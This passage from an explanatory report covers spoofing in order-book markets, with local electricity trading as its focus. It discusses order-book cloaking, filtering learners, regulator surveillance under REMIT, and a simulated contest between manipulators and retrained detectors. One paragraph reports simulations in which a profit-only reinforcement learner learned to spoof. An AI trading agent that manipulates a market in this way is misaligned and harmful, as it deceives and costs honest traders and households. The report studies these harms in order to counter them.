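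In simulations, *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) also found that spoofing harmed traders who read the order book, and that the harm grew with the size of the false orders up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who also used simulations, found spoofing much less profitable and less harmful in markets with high liquidity, where there are many orders to trade against. A small local electricity market with an order book would therefore be more exposed than a national exchange. The local markets simulated by Mukherjee and colleagues had no order book, so nobody could have spoofed them in this way.

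### Hiding the best prices

*A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes that exchanges hide the K best price levels on each side of the order book from all traders, while still matching orders against the full book. If the highest offers to buy are 99, 98 and 97 and the lowest offers to sell are 101, 102 and 103, then with K = 1 traders see only the buy orders at 98 and below and the sell orders at 102 and above. They still see every completed trade immediately.

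Cloaking pushes false orders further from the prices that matter most to learners. It also makes spoofing riskier, because the manipulator finds it harder to see whether a false order is about to be filled, though honest traders lose the same information.

The table shows the combined gains of 64 honest traders in three simulated markets. The markets differ both in volatility and in how much traders know about the security's value. Traders know little in the calm market and a lot in the volatile one. A range means the simulation had several stable outcomes.

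| Market | No spoofing, full book | Spoofing possible, full book | Spoofing possible, one level hidden | Spoofing possible, two levels hidden | Spoofing possible, four levels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 42,225 | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,894 | 41,664–41,672 |
| Moderate | 42,089 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,823 | 38,917–41,769 |
| Volatile | 41,700–41,869 | 41,710 | 41,192–41,593 | 41,211 | 39,680–39,681 |

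In the calm market, spoofing reduced honest traders' gains by 432, or about 1%. Hiding one level of the order book stopped the spoofing completely but recovered only about a third of the loss, leaving honest traders 277 worse off than they were with no spoofing and a full book. In the moderate market, hiding one level stopped the spoofing in three of four stable outcomes. In the volatile market, it did more harm than good, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time traders saw them. Hiding four levels could make learning from the book nearly useless.

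Honest traders bear the cost of cloaking even when nobody is trying to manipulate the market. In the calm market, hiding one level is worthwhile only if spoofing would otherwise occur at least 64% of the time (277 ÷ 432). In the moderate market, the threshold is between about 17% and 50%. These estimates are rough because the gains are uncertain by 100 or more in either direction. In the model, the manipulator always spoofed when the full book was visible, which favours cloaking. Short-term electricity prices can change quickly with the wind forecast, so an intraday electricity market might be closer to the volatile case.

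Manipulators can try to uncover the hidden prices. In the simulations this was sometimes profitable, but the profits were erratic, and the attempts led to unwanted trades and made the manipulation easier to notice.

Traders can also protect themselves without a change to the exchange. Wang and colleagues tested learners that ignored one price level where false orders were likely to appear. In the calm market with spoofing, honest traders gained about 42,116 with this filter, compared with 41,687 for ordinary learners. That was almost exactly what ordinary learners earned without spoofing. The filter did better than cloaking because it removed less information. A manipulator could move its orders to another level, but they had less effect there. A second version of the learner made slightly more generous offers and so completed more trades. The false signal faded faster because traders could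 learn from real transaction prices.

Another proposal is to charge a fee for every cancelled order. Critics say this would also discourage market makers, who help others trade by constantly offering to buy and sell, and might slow a market's recovery after a crash. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which evaluates compliance controls for autonomous trading agents, instead limits the influence of unfilled orders by capping how far visible orders can move the price.

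### What a regulator can compare

A household in the local market sees one price at a time. Even if the price signal is authenticated, it can't tell whether a high price reflects scarcity or whether its neighbour is receiving much less for the same electricity. A regulator with everyone's bills can calculate the unexplained gap in each period:

unexplained gap = average price charged to buyers − average price paid to sellers − permitted charges

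If buyers pay 31 cents, sellers receive 14, and network charges and taxes account for 8, then 9 cents are unexplained. These permitted charges must be subtracted because honest suppliers also charge more for electricity than they pay for it.

The direction of the errors is another clue. In the simulation by Mukherjee and colleagues, the utility never gave a household a better price than the true one, whereas accidental errors should sometimes favour customers. If errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of ten in a row going against customers would be 1 in 1,024. Real billing errors can persist for days, so a regulator would need a longer record, as well as a trustworthy reference price.

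On an exchange, the regulator's main advantage is knowing who placed each order. Wang and colleagues cite a study of spoofing on the Korean stock exchange that relied on complete order records for individual accounts. These records show whether the same trader placed large orders on one side, cancelled them and then profited on the other. Cancellations alone prove little, because traders cancel 95% of limit orders on the US exchange NASDAQ, half of them in less than a second, according to another study they cite. Cloaking would not interfere with this surveillance, since the exchange still has the full order book.

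The EU's rules against manipulation in wholesale energy markets, known as REMIT, require exchanges and brokers to monitor trading. A 2024 revision expanded their duty to report suspected abuse to national regulators and to ACER. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025* counts 456 suspected breaches under review at the end of 2025. That figure isn't limited to spoofing, because the rules also cover gas and insider trading. New data-reporting rules followed in January 2026, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q1 2026*. GRIP's *ACER tightens algo trading as Hungarian spoofing penalty signals crackdown* describes how regulators are extending surveillance to high-frequency and automated orders. ACER was due to begin its own cross-border investigations in the second half of 2026, according to the Lithuanian regulator's notice *ACER Unveils its Playbook to Investigate Cross border REMIT Energy Market Abuse*.

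Enforcement is slow compared with automated trading. The Bulgarian regulator issued its fine almost a year after the manipulation ended and more than two years after it began. The EU rules also focus on wholesale trading, so a utility that overcharged 20 households in a local market might not appear in the data.

Learned traders complicate the question of intent. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews simulations in which a reinforcement learner learned to spoof when its only goal was profit. It needed only the ability to place and cancel orders. An aggregator that rewarded its trading software only for profit could therefore manipulate a market without meaning to. The US definition of spoofing requires intent to cancel, which is hard to establish for a learned policy. The EU's energy rules don't always require intent, so the aggregator could not rely on ignorance as a defence.

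### What evasion costs the manipulator

A manipulator can change its behaviour to avoid detection, and the regulator can then train a better detector. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) simulates several rounds of this contest. The first detector learned to distinguish a manipulator's orders from a market maker's. The manipulator then adapted its orders to resemble the market maker's more closely, and the regulator retrained the detector on every version of the manipulator's orders seen so far.

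| Manipulator's version | Effect on price | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | none existed yet | 100% | 411 |
| First adaptation | 50% | 0.6% | 100% | 362 |
| Second adaptation | 30% | 0% | 100% | 310 |
| Third adaptation | 22% | 0% | 100% | 303 |

Each detector was almost useless against the manipulator's next version, but the manipulator lost most of its influence on the price by avoiding detection. The same trading strategy without false orders earned 324, so manipulation no longer brought a measurable benefit by the second adaptation. Even the honest market maker had 15% of the original effect on price. A regulator that judged its detector only by the number of manipulators caught would miss this deterrent effect.

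Wang and Wellman warn that a manipulator that adapts more cleverly might evade detection and keep more of its influence. The perfect scores after retraining come from a test with only one type of honest trader. Real traders vary far more, so false alarms would be more likely. Wang and Wellman used simulated orders because there are too few confirmed cases of real manipulation to train a detector.

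Detectors also need to examine several price levels of the order book together. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) explains that spoofing often involves orders at several levels within milliseconds. A test that examined each level separately could miss the pattern.
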